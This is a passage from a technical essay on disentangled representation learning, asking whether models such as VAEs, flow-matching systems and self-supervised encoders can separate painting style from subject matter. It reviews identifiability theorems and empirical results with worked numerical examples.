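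β-VAE raises the price of all three parts. Kim and Mnih, in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), argue that extra pressure on I(x; z) may be neither necessary nor desirable, since a good code should carry information about the picture. Their method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing the total correlation exactly would require the codes of the whole training set at every step. FactorVAE therefore trains a second network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, in which each coordinate comes from a different picture. The more easily the network can tell them apart, the more dependent the coordinates are. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, penalise the same quantity in their β-TCVAE but estimate it from samples without a second network.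 They found a strong relation between low total correlation and disentanglement in models trained this way.

Kim and Mnih say that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful disentangling. For paintings, even its necessity is doubtful. In a collection where content and style each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.6, a code that records content in one coordinate and style in the other has a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.6²), or about 0.22 nats. The rotated code from the four-pictures example has a total correlation of zero, because its coordinates u and v are uncorrelated and jointly normal, and therefore independent. The total correlation penalty therefore favours the rotated code, which mixes content with style.

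### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unlabelled pictures would not be enough to identify the right variables, even if content and style were independent. They considered a code z with at least two coordinates that vary independently, so that its density is p(z) = ∏ p(z_i). For any such code, there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. In symbols, ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

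The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each coordinate by its rank, meaning the share of codes with a lower value. The ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank into the matching value of a standard normal distribution. A rank of 0.5 becomes 0, and a rank of 0.9 becomes 1.28.
3. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. As in factor analysis, the rotation leaves the standard normal distribution unchanged.
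4. Reverse steps 2 and 1 to return to the original scales.

For step 3, Locatello and colleagues give a formula that works in any number of dimensions, d. For any α between 0 and 0.5, let w be the vector whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). The matrix A = I − 2wwᵀ preserves all lengths and has no zero entries. It is a reflection, which serves the same purpose as a rotation. Each α gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many ways to mix the coordinates.

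We can apply the construction to harbour scenes with one content variable, which runs from open water (0) to a crowded quay (1), and one style variable, which runs from smooth (0) to rough brushwork (1). Both are spread evenly and are independent. A rotation by 45 degrees gives:

| Content, style | Normal values | After rotation | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
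| 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 1.28 | −0.91, 0.91 | 0.18, 0.82 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 1.28, 1.28 | 0, 1.81 | 0.50, 0.97 |

Making the brushwork rougher (first row to second) changes both new coordinates, and so does adding boats (first row to third). Yet across the whole collection, the new coordinates are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the old ones. Converting the coordinates to a normal distribution before rotating them, and back afterwards, makes this possible. Rotating the evenly spread coordinates directly would visibly change their distribution, turning a square of codes into a diamond.

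Two generators can therefore produce the same collection. One takes content and style as its inputs, while the other takes the new code, undoes the mixing and then produces the same pictures. Every picture has the same probability under both, so no number of unlabelled pictures can show which generator made them. A method that recovers the inputs of one generator fails to recover the inputs of the other.

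The theorem rules out a guarantee for subsets of coordinates as well as for single coordinates. Reversing the mixing also involves every coordinate, so changing any new coordinate changes all the old ones, including those for content. Therefore, no non-empty set of new coordinates can satisfy restrictiveness, the condition that changing the set changes only the style.

Specialists had expected a result like this. Locatello and colleagues cite a similar one from 1999 in nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the study of how to recover independent signals from mixtures of them. They say their main new contribution is explicitly constructing a completely entangled code. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, but they expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors.

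Separation may still be possible in practice. A follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), points out that the theorem ignores the structure that real generative processes may have. A generator that has to unmix its variables before producing an image may be much more complicated than one that uses the original variables directly, and a training method might be unlikely to find it. Whether this happens depends on inductive biases, meaning whatever makes a model prefer one of several solutions that fit equally well. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the model needs such biases to select particular solutions, and that the biases must match the data for those solutions to be the right ones.

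### Twelve thousand models

To find out whether existing methods had suitable biases, Locatello and colleagues tested six: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. DIP-VAE penalises correlations between coordinates, and AnnealedVAE gradually raises the capacity of the code, as Burgess and colleagues had proposed. They trained 12,600 models, using six strengths of regularisation for each method, 50 random seeds for each strength and seven data sets. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's initial weights. Every model had the same architecture and ten latent coordinates.

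The simple pictures showed dSprites shapes, toy objects, cars, or solid shapes in a coloured room. Each data set came with its true factors, such as position, size and viewing angle. Three data sets were variants of dSprites, including Scream-dSprites, which replaced the black background with a random patch of Munch's *The Scream* in a random shade.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the remaining 41%. A poor setting with a good seed often scored higher than a good setting with a bad seed. Locatello and colleagues fixed the range of strengths in advance, so some methods might have scored higher with more tuning, but tuning would not remove the variation between seeds.

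Users could accept such variation if they could recognise the good models. But the quantities they can compute without labels, including the reconstruction error and the total correlation, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Borrowing settings from a labelled data set did not help much either. Locatello and colleagues picked the setting that had scored best in one run and compared it with a randomly chosen model. With a new seed but the same data set and disentanglement score, the picked setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was different too. Someone with a thousand unlabelled paintings could therefore train fifty models and be unable to tell which of them, if any, separated style well.

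Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement helps a classifier learn from fewer labels. They divided the classifier's accuracy with 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000, and found that higher disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. The finding is limited because few of the models were well disentangled, and they caution that other models might give a different result.

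They also found that the penalties made the coordinates less correlated in codes sampled with the encoder's noise, as intended. But in the means, which usually serve as the representation, a stronger penalty made the coordinates more correlated for most of the methods.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* extended the study to more than 14,000 models and added an eighth data set, MPI3D, with images of a robotic arm. The conclusions stayed the same. It also reports that reconstructions on Scream-dSprites lost the identity of the shapes. A likely reason is that the painted background covers most of the picture, so the models used their limited capacity on it. Although this data set includes a painting, the painting served as noise behind the object, and none of the labelled factors was a style.

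In his thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) reports that labels for as little as 0.01–0.5% of a data set were enough to train and identify disentangled models.

### Why VAEs line up with the axes at all

It is odd that VAEs find the right axes as often as they do if nothing in the data singles them out. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces this to the encoder, which usually adds independent noise to each coordinate to save computation. The paper shows that this choice pushes the decoder towards local orthogonality, meaning that small changes to different coordinates alter the picture in unrelated ways. For each coordinate, we can list how much each pixel changes when that coordinate increases slightly. Two such lists are orthogonal if multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding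 up the products gives zero.

A small calculation shows how the noise has this effect. Suppose the decoder is linear, one step in content changes the picture by 3 units, one step in style changes it by 1 unit, and the two changes are orthogonal. If J is the matrix whose columns are these changes, JᵀJ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives a formula for the best encoder noise, which in this simple case (with β and the variance of the pixel noise both equal to 1) becomes

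Σ⁻¹ = I + JᵀJ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. With separate coordinates for content and style, Σ⁻¹ has 10 and 2 on its diagonal. The best noise is therefore independent in the two coordinates, with variances of 0.1 and 0.5, and the encoder can produce it exactly.

If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, each new coordinate changes the picture in a way that overlaps with the other, and Σ⁻¹ has diagonal entries of 6 and off-diagonal entries of 4. The best noise is now correlated between the coordinates, which the encoder cannot produce. The closest noise it can produce lowers the training objective by ½ ln(36/20), or about 0.29 nats per picture. The two codes describe the collection equally well, but the VAE's objective is higher for the unrotated one. The impossibility theorem does not exclude this, because it concerns what can be learned from the distribution of pictures, and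 the VAE's objective also depends on how closely a restricted encoder can match the best noise.

The tie-break does not always separate content from style. If steps in content and style both changed the picture by 3 units, JᵀJ would be the same after any rotation, and the objective would score all the rotated codes equally. If the effects of content and style overlapped, the best code would use the orthogonal mixtures of the two that explained the pictures most efficiently. Rolínek and colleagues compare this to principal components analysis, whose directions often mix properties that a person would keep apart.

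Allen formalizes the idea by defining a model as disentangled if the distribution of its pictures splits into independent one-dimensional factors and each coordinate controls one of them. Allen proves that a smooth generator with independent inputs meets this definition if and only if different coordinates change the picture in orthogonal directions and the size of the change from one coordinate does not depend on the values of the others. When both conditions hold, along with some technical ones, the factors are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to their order and sign.

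A VAE encourages these conditions only on average over the region of codes that the encoder uses for each picture, and it encourages the second only approximately. Allen suggests that this may be why Locatello and colleagues saw such inconsistent results. It may also explain the effect of β, since a higher value widens the regions and makes them overlap, so the conditions apply to more codes. *Disentangling Disentanglement*, Allen's informal summary of the work, still lists why disentanglement does not appear more reliably as an open question.

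To test the explanation, one can take the independent noise away. Allen trained VAEs on dSprites with independent noise and with freely correlated noise. Disentanglement broadly rose with β in the first group and showed no clear trend in the second. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, made a similar comparison. They replaced the encoder's independent noise with a flexible distribution and left the rest of the β-VAE unchanged, calling the result β-FlowVAE. Their averages over ten seeds, on the disentanglement score of Eastwood and Williams, were:

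| Data set | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | β-FlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3DShapes | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

If independence between coordinates were the main cause of disentanglement, the flexible encoder should have improved it, because it can match the prior more closely. Instead, the average score fell by about half on dSprites and by two thirds on 3DShapes (the solid shapes in a coloured room). This is good evidence that the encoder's noise matters more than researchers had assumed. The newer experiments explain the successes of VAEs, but VAEs are still unreliable. Scores varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for β-VAE on 3DShapes, and a score of 0.30 is low for pictures as simple as dSprites.

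### When recovery is provably possible

Simon and colleagues say their results challenge the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. They prove that the factors are identifiable, up to their order and the scale used for each, even if they aren't independent. The proof mainly assumes that changes to different factors alter the picture in orthogonal directions and that every combination of factor values can occur.

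Their example of a ball on a rectangular field shows why both assumptions are needed. One could record the ball's position by its distances along two adjacent sides of the field, or by its distance and angle from the centre. In both descriptions, small changes in the two variables move the ball in directions at right angles to each other, so both satisfy orthogonality. But only the first allows every combination of values. With the second, a ball near a corner is on the field, but a ball at the same distance from the centre towards the middle of a side would be off it.

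Allen cites a proof by Buchholz and colleagues that functions with orthogonality alone are not identifiable. Simon and colleagues therefore add technical requirements, including one that rules out effects that appear only when several factors change together. Their result is compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues because it applies to a restricted set of generators, which generally excludes the one that mixes content and style.

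An experiment tested the theory by training 720 invertible networks on artificial numerical data with three, six or nine factors. Networks with an orthogonality constraint often recovered the factors almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. Networks without the constraint fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. The data were designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the experiment confirms that the method works when those assumptions are true, but does not show how often they are true.

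*When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* by Horan and colleagues (2021) gives an earlier positive result under a stricter condition. As Simon and colleagues describe it, the generator must be a local isometry, meaning that small steps of equal size in the code must change the picture by equal amounts, whatever their direction or starting point. The only remaining ambiguity is then essentially a rotation, which classical linear ICA can resolve if the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed.

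### Do paintings meet the conditions?

Independence is the easiest assumption to reject, because subject and style vary together in almost any collection of art. The result of Simon and colleagues does not require independence, but it does require every combination of factors to be possible. They argue that this is part of what it means for two factors to be separate. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for instance, but a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. An Early Renaissance painting of a railway station is also imaginable, but none exists. Historical collections lack many such combinations of subject and style, and a model can learn only from the pictures it has.

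Orthogonality is harder to judge. Changes to fine brushwork and large-scale layout might be nearly orthogonal, since variation from one pixel to the next tends to cancel out when it is multiplied by a smooth change and summed over a wide area. Changes to palette and subject are probably not orthogonal. For example, using greyer paint for the sea and replacing part of the sea with a stone quay both make the same blue pixels greyer.

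The requirement that one coordinate's effect not depend on the others also looks unrealistic. Shifting from a blue palette to a brown one would change a seascape greatly but a desert scene very little. A local isometry would have to meet this requirement too, and a step in style would have to change as many pixels, and by as much, as a step in subject.

All these results also assume that the model has about as many latent variables as the data have factors. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) argues that real data probably involve many more factors than the model has latent variables, so the model learns a low-dimensional summary of a complicated process. Ten latent variables might suit dSprites, which has five factors. A painting depends on many more factors, including the objects, their arrangement, the light, the pigments, the support and the painter's habits.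 With only ten latent variables, some would have to represent several factors.

Even if a collection met every condition, the method would return coordinates in no particular order, and someone would still have to decide which of them counted as style. That might take only a few labels or an hour of moving sliders, but the decision would depend on the definition of style.

There is little direct evidence from paintings, but the portrait VAE of Shaik and colleagues fits the theory because it needed an art historian's judgements to produce intermediate styles.

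### Combinations the model has never seen

Separating the factors would be most useful for making pictures that combine them in new ways, such as a Cubist harbour when all the harbours in the collection are Impressionist. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models with well-separated factors can produce such combinations.

The researchers could not rely on unlabelled training to produce models that separate the factors, so they used a task with some supervision. The model receives two pictures and the name of one property, and has to produce the first picture with that property taken from the second. If the property is shape, for example, the output keeps the first picture's position and rotation but has the second picture's shape. The model encodes both pictures, copies the relevant coordinates from the second picture's code into the first's, and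 decodes the result. This is the same operation as the Cubist edit of a harbour scene. Many of the models separated the factors very well, and the analysis concentrated on those with alignment scores typically above 0.95.

Montero and colleagues left whole ranges of combinations out of the training data. In dSprites, squares appeared only on the left side of the picture, although other shapes appeared on the right. In 3DShapes, the pill-shaped object never had a colour from the second half of the colour range, which includes blue and purple. In MPI3D, cylinders were missing from half of the vertical positions.

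The models then failed on the missing combinations. Given a square on the right, they typically drew an ellipse in the correct place. A blue pill became a blue sphere, and a cylinder became a pyramid at the correct height. The errors came from the encoder as well as the decoder, which had never drawn a square on the right. The encoder gave unseen combinations codes that overlapped with those of familiar pictures, most clearly in dSprites and 3DShapes. The coordinates were well separated for the combinations in the training data but did not keep their meaning for new ones.

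The difficulty depends on how much is missing. Montero and colleagues found earlier that disentangled models succeeded when only one exact combination of all the factors was absent, probably because they could interpolate between close neighbours. The models failed when every example of some pairing was absent. Schott and colleagues compared 17 approaches and found moderate success on artificial data such as 3DShapes but a marked drop on more realistic pictures.

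A high disentanglement score on a collection of paintings would therefore not show that the model's style coordinates work for new pairings of style and subject. Formally, restrictiveness and consistency apply to pictures generated from new combinations of codes, and the model may fail on those combinations. An experimenter would have to hold back some pairings, such as all Cubist harbours, and test the style edit on them.

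It is unclear how far the result applies to paintings, because the test pictures showed one simple object each, the models were small, and none of the factors was a style. Montero and colleagues found that the models made larger errors in shape than in position, size or colour. If that pattern held for art, a change of palette might transfer to an unfamiliar subject more easily than Cubism, which changes the shapes.

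## What extra information separates style from content?

Two generators can give every picture the same probability but differ in which pictures they represent as having something in common. Pairs of related pictures can therefore distinguish generators that single pictures cannot. In the four-picture example, the Impressionist and Cubist harbours have the codes (−1, −1) and (−1, +1), so the first coordinate is the same for both. In the rotated code they are (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0), so both coordinates change. Requiring one coordinate to stay constant whenever the subject does rules out the rotated code.

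### What pairs recover

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a general version of this. They studied networks that learn from altered copies of a picture, such as crops and recoloured versions, instead of labels. Their model splits the code into two groups of variables. The group c is the same in both pictures of a pair, and the group s may change:

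x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃).

Here "content" (c) means only what stays the same within a pair, and "style" (s) means only what may change. If the copies differ in position, position is "style". To avoid confusion with painting style, we can call c the shared variables and s the changing variables.

The theorem makes these main assumptions:

- The generator f is smooth and reversible, so each picture has exactly one code.
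- Almost every combination of shared and changing variables has a positive probability density.
- The shared variables never differ within a pair.
- Every changing variable has some chance of changing, alone or with others, and can then take any value close to its old one.
- The modeller knows how many shared variables there are.

Independence is not on the list. The variables may be correlated, and the shared ones may influence the changing ones.

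In the version closest to practice, an encoder g produces as many numbers as there are shared variables, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is small when the two pictures in a pair have similar codes. An encoder could make this term zero by giving every picture the same code, so the second term rewards high entropy, meaning codes that are spread out. The best encoder keeps as much information as it can without distinguishing between the two pictures in a pair.

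The proof is by contradiction. If an output depended on a changing variable anywhere, some pairs would differ in that output with positive probability, and the first term could not be zero. The output therefore depends on c alone. Maximum entropy also forces the codes to fill their space evenly, so ĉ = h(c) for some invertible h.

The encoder thus recovers all the information in the shared variables and nothing else, but it doesn't recover each variable separately. If c consisted of the number of boats and the height of the horizon, each new coordinate could mix the two. This doesn't weaken the subset claim, which is about the set of coordinates as a whole.

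The theorem does not recover the changing variables, even as a group. Suppose we code the four pictures as (content, content + style). The first coordinate is constant within each same-subject pair, and changing the second alters only the style, so the second coordinate is restrictive. But it isn't consistent, because the style can change while the second coordinate stays fixed. The Impressionist harbour has the code (−1, −2), and if we change only the first coordinate to +1 to get an orchard, the style becomes −3, far beyond Impressionist.

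von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with five shared and five changing variables. They measured how well the recovered code predicted each group, using R², the proportion of variance explained:

| Data | Shared variables | Changing variables |
|---|---|---|
| All variables independent, every changing variable changes | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Same, but each changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
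| Also correlated within each group | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Changing variables also depend on shared ones | 0.99 | 0.80 |

When s depends on c, any accurate record of c also predicts s, so the 0.80 does not mean that the separation failed. The 0.37 comes from spare coordinates. Correlated variables need fewer coordinates, and the encoder filled the unused ones with information about the changing variables because that raised the entropy.

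An experiment with rendered pictures of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, also showed how much the choice of alterations affects what counts as "style". With colour distortion, the code kept the object's position (R² of 0.61) but lost the background colour (0.01). With large crops, it kept the background colour (1.00) but lost the position (0.09). Neither alteration changes the kind of object, so in theory the code should always have kept that information. But a classifier could identify the object reliably only when the experimenters combined the two alterations, scoring at least 0.97, compared with at most 0.42 for either one alone. With only one alteration, the encoder had apparently relied on other features that also stayed the same within a pair and were easier to learn.

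### One subject in several styles

The original paper does not apply the theorem to paintings, so this application is an inference. Suppose a collection contained many subjects, each painted in several styles. Pairs with the same subject would identify the content variables as a group. To identify painting style, we would need pairs with the same style and different subjects, because the theorem uses "content" for whatever stays the same within a pair. The Impressionist harbour and orchard are such a pair, and v − u is −1.41 for both, which gives the style.

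With both kinds of pair, we could learn one group of coordinates that depends only on content and another that depends only on style. These coordinates would satisfy readability, restrictiveness and consistency if the two groups together determine the picture. Ruta and colleagues used pairs with the same style to train their style embedding, but it has no generator, so we can't use it to test restrictiveness or consistency.

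If painters of one style also favour certain subjects, the outcome depends on how strongly they do. A moderate preference violates none of the assumptions, since the theorem allows dependence between style and content. The content variables would still predict the style, as in the last row of the table, but the groups would be correct.

If every Impressionist picture in the collection showed water, pairs of Impressionist pictures would share the water as well as the brushwork, and no encoder could separate the two. If almost all of them showed water, the few Impressionist deserts would eventually be enough for an encoder to exclude water from the style variables, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training. With only a few thousand paintings, an encoder might make only a small error by including it.

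Same-subject pairs have a similar weakness. A Cubist who paints the harbour may leave out half the boats, which puts the number of boats among the changing variables. Painters also seldom repeat one another's subjects closely enough to provide pairs, so researchers usually generate them, as Ruta and colleagues did.

### Collections without pairs

It is much easier to find a set of Impressionist pictures and a set of Cubist pictures with no correspondence between them. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, study what such sets, or domains, can reveal. They assume that every domain draws its content from the same distribution and has its own distribution of styles. The encoder must then meet two requirements:

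- Its content output has the same distribution in every domain.
- Within each domain, its content output is independent of its style output.

Such an encoder provably recovers content and style, each as a group and up to an invertible map. The proof requires the true content and style to be independent as groups, though the variables within a group may depend on each other. It also requires the style distributions to differ enough between domains. Two domains can be enough, whereas earlier results needed 2d + 1 domains for d style variables, or 21 for ten variables.

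Nobody knows in advance how many style variables there are. If the style group is large enough to hold the whole picture, the content output can be a constant, which meets both requirements because it has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of everything. Shrestha and Fu rule this out by also requiring as few active style variables as possible.

They tested a GAN with 384 content and 128 style variables on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. Content was the animal's pose, and style was its appearance, such as the breed. Without the sparsity condition, changing the content variables hardly affected the pose, as the loophole predicts. With the condition, both groups of variables had visible effects. Pictures with the same content code and different style codes differed by 0.50 on a perceptual scale, against 0.16 for an earlier method, at about the same image quality.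 The style variables therefore affect the picture, but this measurement doesn't rule out that they also change the pose.

Shrestha and Fu did not test paintings, for which the assumption of a common content distribution looks wrong. Suppose a collection's Impressionist pictures are 70% landscapes and 30% still lifes, while its Cubist pictures are 20% landscapes and 80% still lifes. An encoder that recorded the subject correctly would violate the first requirement. Another encoder could satisfy it by assigning the content codes of Cubist still lifes to 50 of every 70 Impressionist landscapes. Repainting those 70 landscapes in a Cubist style would then turn 50 of them into still lifes.

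*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removes one of the two difficulties. It replaces independence with the requirement that changes in content and changes in style alter the picture in orthogonal directions. Style may then depend on content, so an Impressionist could use shorter strokes for foliage than for walls. But all domains must still have the same distribution of content, so Impressionists as a group could not paint more foliage than Cubists.

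They also examine approximate orthogonality. The content group is still correct, but the learned style may contain traces of content. How large these traces can be depends on how far the two kinds of change are from orthogonal and how strongly content affects the picture. Changes to palette and subject are unlikely to be orthogonal, so a style code learned this way from paintings would probably contain some information about the subject.

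### Separating the features of an existing network

One can find better axes for the features that an existing network computes, without training a new model. *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (Ngweta, Maity and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for this called PISCO. It assumes that the features are a linear mixture of the true factors, u = Az, with an unknown matrix A. Here "style" means any factor that doesn't cause the outcome one wants to predict, so it can be a rotation or a colour scheme as well as an artistic style.

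PISCO needs an altered version of each picture, for example one that style transfer software has repainted. It then finds the new axes in two steps:

1. For each kind of alteration, a linear regression predicts whether a picture is an original (−1) or an altered version (+1). Its weights define one style coordinate.
2. For content, the method looks for directions along which the features vary greatly across the collection but hardly change between a picture and its altered version. These are the leading eigenvectors of V − λD, where V measures the overall variation, D measures the changes due to the alterations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

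We can try this on the rotated code of the four pictures, treating the Cubist pictures as altered versions of the Impressionist ones. Each alteration adds (−1.41, +1.41), so the regression finds the direction v − u, which is the style. For content, V is the identity matrix and D has 2 on its diagonal and −2 elsewhere. With λ = 1, V − D has eigenvalue 1 for u + v and −3 for v − u, so the method picks u + v, which is the content, and has undone the rotation.

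Ngweta and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a large λ, the method recovers each style factor up to scale and the content factors as a group. They also report that classifiers that ignored the style coordinates did better on pictures with unfamiliar styles. Style is then a true subset of the coordinates, but in a new code defined partly by using labelled pairs. The result also depends on the linear assumption, which they base on a theorem about contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a network to give related pictures similar codes and unrelated pictures different ones. The theorem's conditions may not hold for a given network.

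A yes-or-no alteration gives one coordinate, so covering twenty movements would require a set of altered pictures and a coordinate for each movement. The features come from an encoder, so the classification results show only that style can be read from those features.

### Learning to blend and running it backwards

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SCFlow*, created the kind of collection that art history lacks, with every subject in every style. They used ControlNet, which guides an image generator with a sketch or similar input, to render each of 10,000 photographs in 51 styles. This gave 510,000 pictures, in which style and subject are therefore independent.

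Their model works on CLIP embeddings of the pictures and learns to blend. One training example consists of three pictures: a harbour in a random style, a random subject in the Cubist style, and the Cubist harbour. The starting point x₀ joins the embeddings of the first two pictures end to end, and the end point x₁ contains the embedding of the Cubist harbour twice, so that the lengths match. Training uses flow matching, which teaches a network to move points from one distribution to another. The network sees a point between the two,

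x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. Following the predicted velocity forwards blends a subject with a style. Following it backwards from a single picture, entered twice, gives a content embedding in the first half of the result and a style embedding in the second half.

A model trained only to blend content and style can also separate them, possibly because its backward step computes an average. This explanation is inferred from the training objective. Many starting points lead to the same Cubist harbour, because the picture that supplies the content has a random style and the picture that supplies the style has a random subject. The best prediction of the velocity at the end point, x₁, is therefore x₁ minus the average of those starting points, and a single backward step, which is the default, lands on that average. For content, the average is the mean embedding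 of this harbour in all the styles. For style, it is the mean embedding of Cubist pictures of all subjects. This fits with what Ma and colleagues observed, that the unwanted part of each embedding resembles the average of the data set. The separation therefore depends heavily on the balance of the collection. If most of the Cubist pictures were still lifes, the average Cubist picture would look like a still life.

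*Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (July 2026) adds a training signal that, unlike the blending objective, compares examples directly by their subject and style labels. At each step, its method, CAtFM, uses the predicted velocity to estimate both end points. It then pulls together the first halves of examples with the same subject and the second halves of examples with the same style, and pushes the others apart.

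Both papers grouped the embeddings automatically and compared the groups with the true labels. The score, normalised mutual information, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when groups and labels are unrelated:

| Method | Content, generated pictures | Style, generated pictures | Style, WikiArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SCFlow, original paper | 0.84 | 0.92 | – |
| SCFlow, 2026 paper | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
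| CAtFM | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

CLIP has the same scores on the generated pictures in both papers, so SCFlow's lower scores in the 2026 paper probably reflect a different training run rather than a harder test. Part of CAtFM's apparent gain may therefore come from a weaker SCFlow baseline.

The last column, which covers real art, matters more for painting. There, CAtFM is only slightly better than the CLIP embeddings it started from, and SCFlow is slightly worse. Only nine of WikiArt's 27 style labels are among the 51 training styles, and its movements are also more varied than the pictures a generator makes from one style prompt. One purely contrastive method scored 0.90 for style on the generated pictures and 0.20 on WikiArt, so a high score on generated pictures is weak evidence of a high score on real ones.

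SCFlow looks better on another test. When Ma and colleagues used it to search WikiArt for works by the same artist, the closest match was correct for 65.3% of queries, compared with 59.4% for CLIP and 64.6% for the style descriptor of Somepalli and colleagues. However, the artists' favourite subjects may have helped SCFlow find matches, as they may have helped that descriptor. SCFlow's content embeddings were almost as good as CLIP's for recognising objects in photographs (66.3% compared with 67.1%).

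The 2026 paper also measured how much content remained in the style embeddings by comparing them with written descriptions of the pictures' subjects. The average similarity was 0.140 for SCFlow and 0.063 for CAtFM, so leakage fell by more than half by this measure. It is hard to say how much content is left, because the similarity between a picture and an unrelated text need not be zero. When decoded into pictures, SCFlow's style embedding for Japanese ink painting still showed recognisable objects, while CAtFM's showed mainly brush textures.

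CAtFM also did better on new styles. On 14 styles that neither model had seen, it misclassified 16% of pictures as one of the 51 familiar styles, compared with 23% for SCFlow.

Both models represent style in a fixed half of the code, as the subset claim describes. However, the experimenters chose that division before training, and the image generator that produced the pictures may not represent style similarly.

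### Changing the decoder during training

*Intervening to Learn and Compose Disentangled Representations* (2025) proposes putting the extra information into the decoder. It adds a small module in front of an ordinary decoder of any complexity. The module handles the concepts that a user wants to control, and its structure changes during training according to the source of each picture.

The idea comes from causal graphs, in which arrows show which variables influence which. Setting a variable from outside removes the arrows that lead into it, because its usual causes no longer affect it. The training data come from several contexts, and in some of them such an intervention has changed how a concept varies. For those pictures, the module modifies the corresponding connections and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so one model can learn from all the contexts together. The paper includes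 an identifiability theorem and reports that users can combine the learned concepts in ways that did not occur in training.

Applying this to painting is again an inference. One context could be a museum collection in which paintings of harbours tend to be Impressionist, and another could be a set of generated pictures with styles assigned at random. The module could learn the link between harbours and Impressionism from the museum pictures and switch it off for the generated ones, so the decoder would not have to treat the link as part of what Impressionism looks like. The method makes better use of pictures with randomly assigned styles, but someone would still have to supply them.

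### Style as what many paintings share

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Natural Latents* (2023), approach the problem without a generator or an encoder. They ask when a latent variable is determined by the things it summarises. Let X₁, …, X_n be several observations, such as paintings, and let Λ be a variable that is meant to capture what they have in common. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

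- *Mediation.* Given Λ, the observations are independent of each other. Once we know Λ, one painting tells us nothing more about the next.
- *Redundancy.* We can work out Λ from any one of the observations. In a weaker version, we can work it out from all of them but one, whichever one we leave out.

With the stronger form of redundancy, any two natural latents for the same observations carry the same information. Suppose that Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy. Once we know Λ, the paintings X₁ and X₂ are independent, yet we can compute Λ′ from either of them alone. Two independent sources can agree on a value every time only if that value is already fixed, so Λ must determine Λ′. If both variables satisfy both conditions, the same argument works in reverse. A standard inequality covers the approximate case:

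H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ. If each term on the right is 0.1 bits, this uncertainty is at most 0.3 bits.

This result bears on the pointers problem. If a person and a model both had a natural latent for the same paintings, the two latents would match, even if the person and the model used quite different representations. But they would match only up to a reversible recoding, so we can't infer which of the model's coordinates hold the latent, or whether any small set of them does.

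Wentworth and Lorell's conditions are hard for painting style to meet, though this is an inference and not their example. Suppose Λ describes only the palette and brushwork of several Monet paintings. Mediation then fails, because Monet returned to the same subjects. Even if we already know the palette and brushwork, three pictures of water lilies make it more likely that the next will show water lilies too. To restore mediation, Λ would have to include how often he painted each subject. A single painting can't reveal that, so the stronger form of redundancy fails instead.

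The weaker form could still hold for a large body of work, since the remaining paintings would show Monet's preferences well enough. The latent would then describe his whole practice, including his choice of subjects, which some art historians count as style. We could not read it from one canvas and copy it to another.

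## Do individual channels of an image GAN control single properties?

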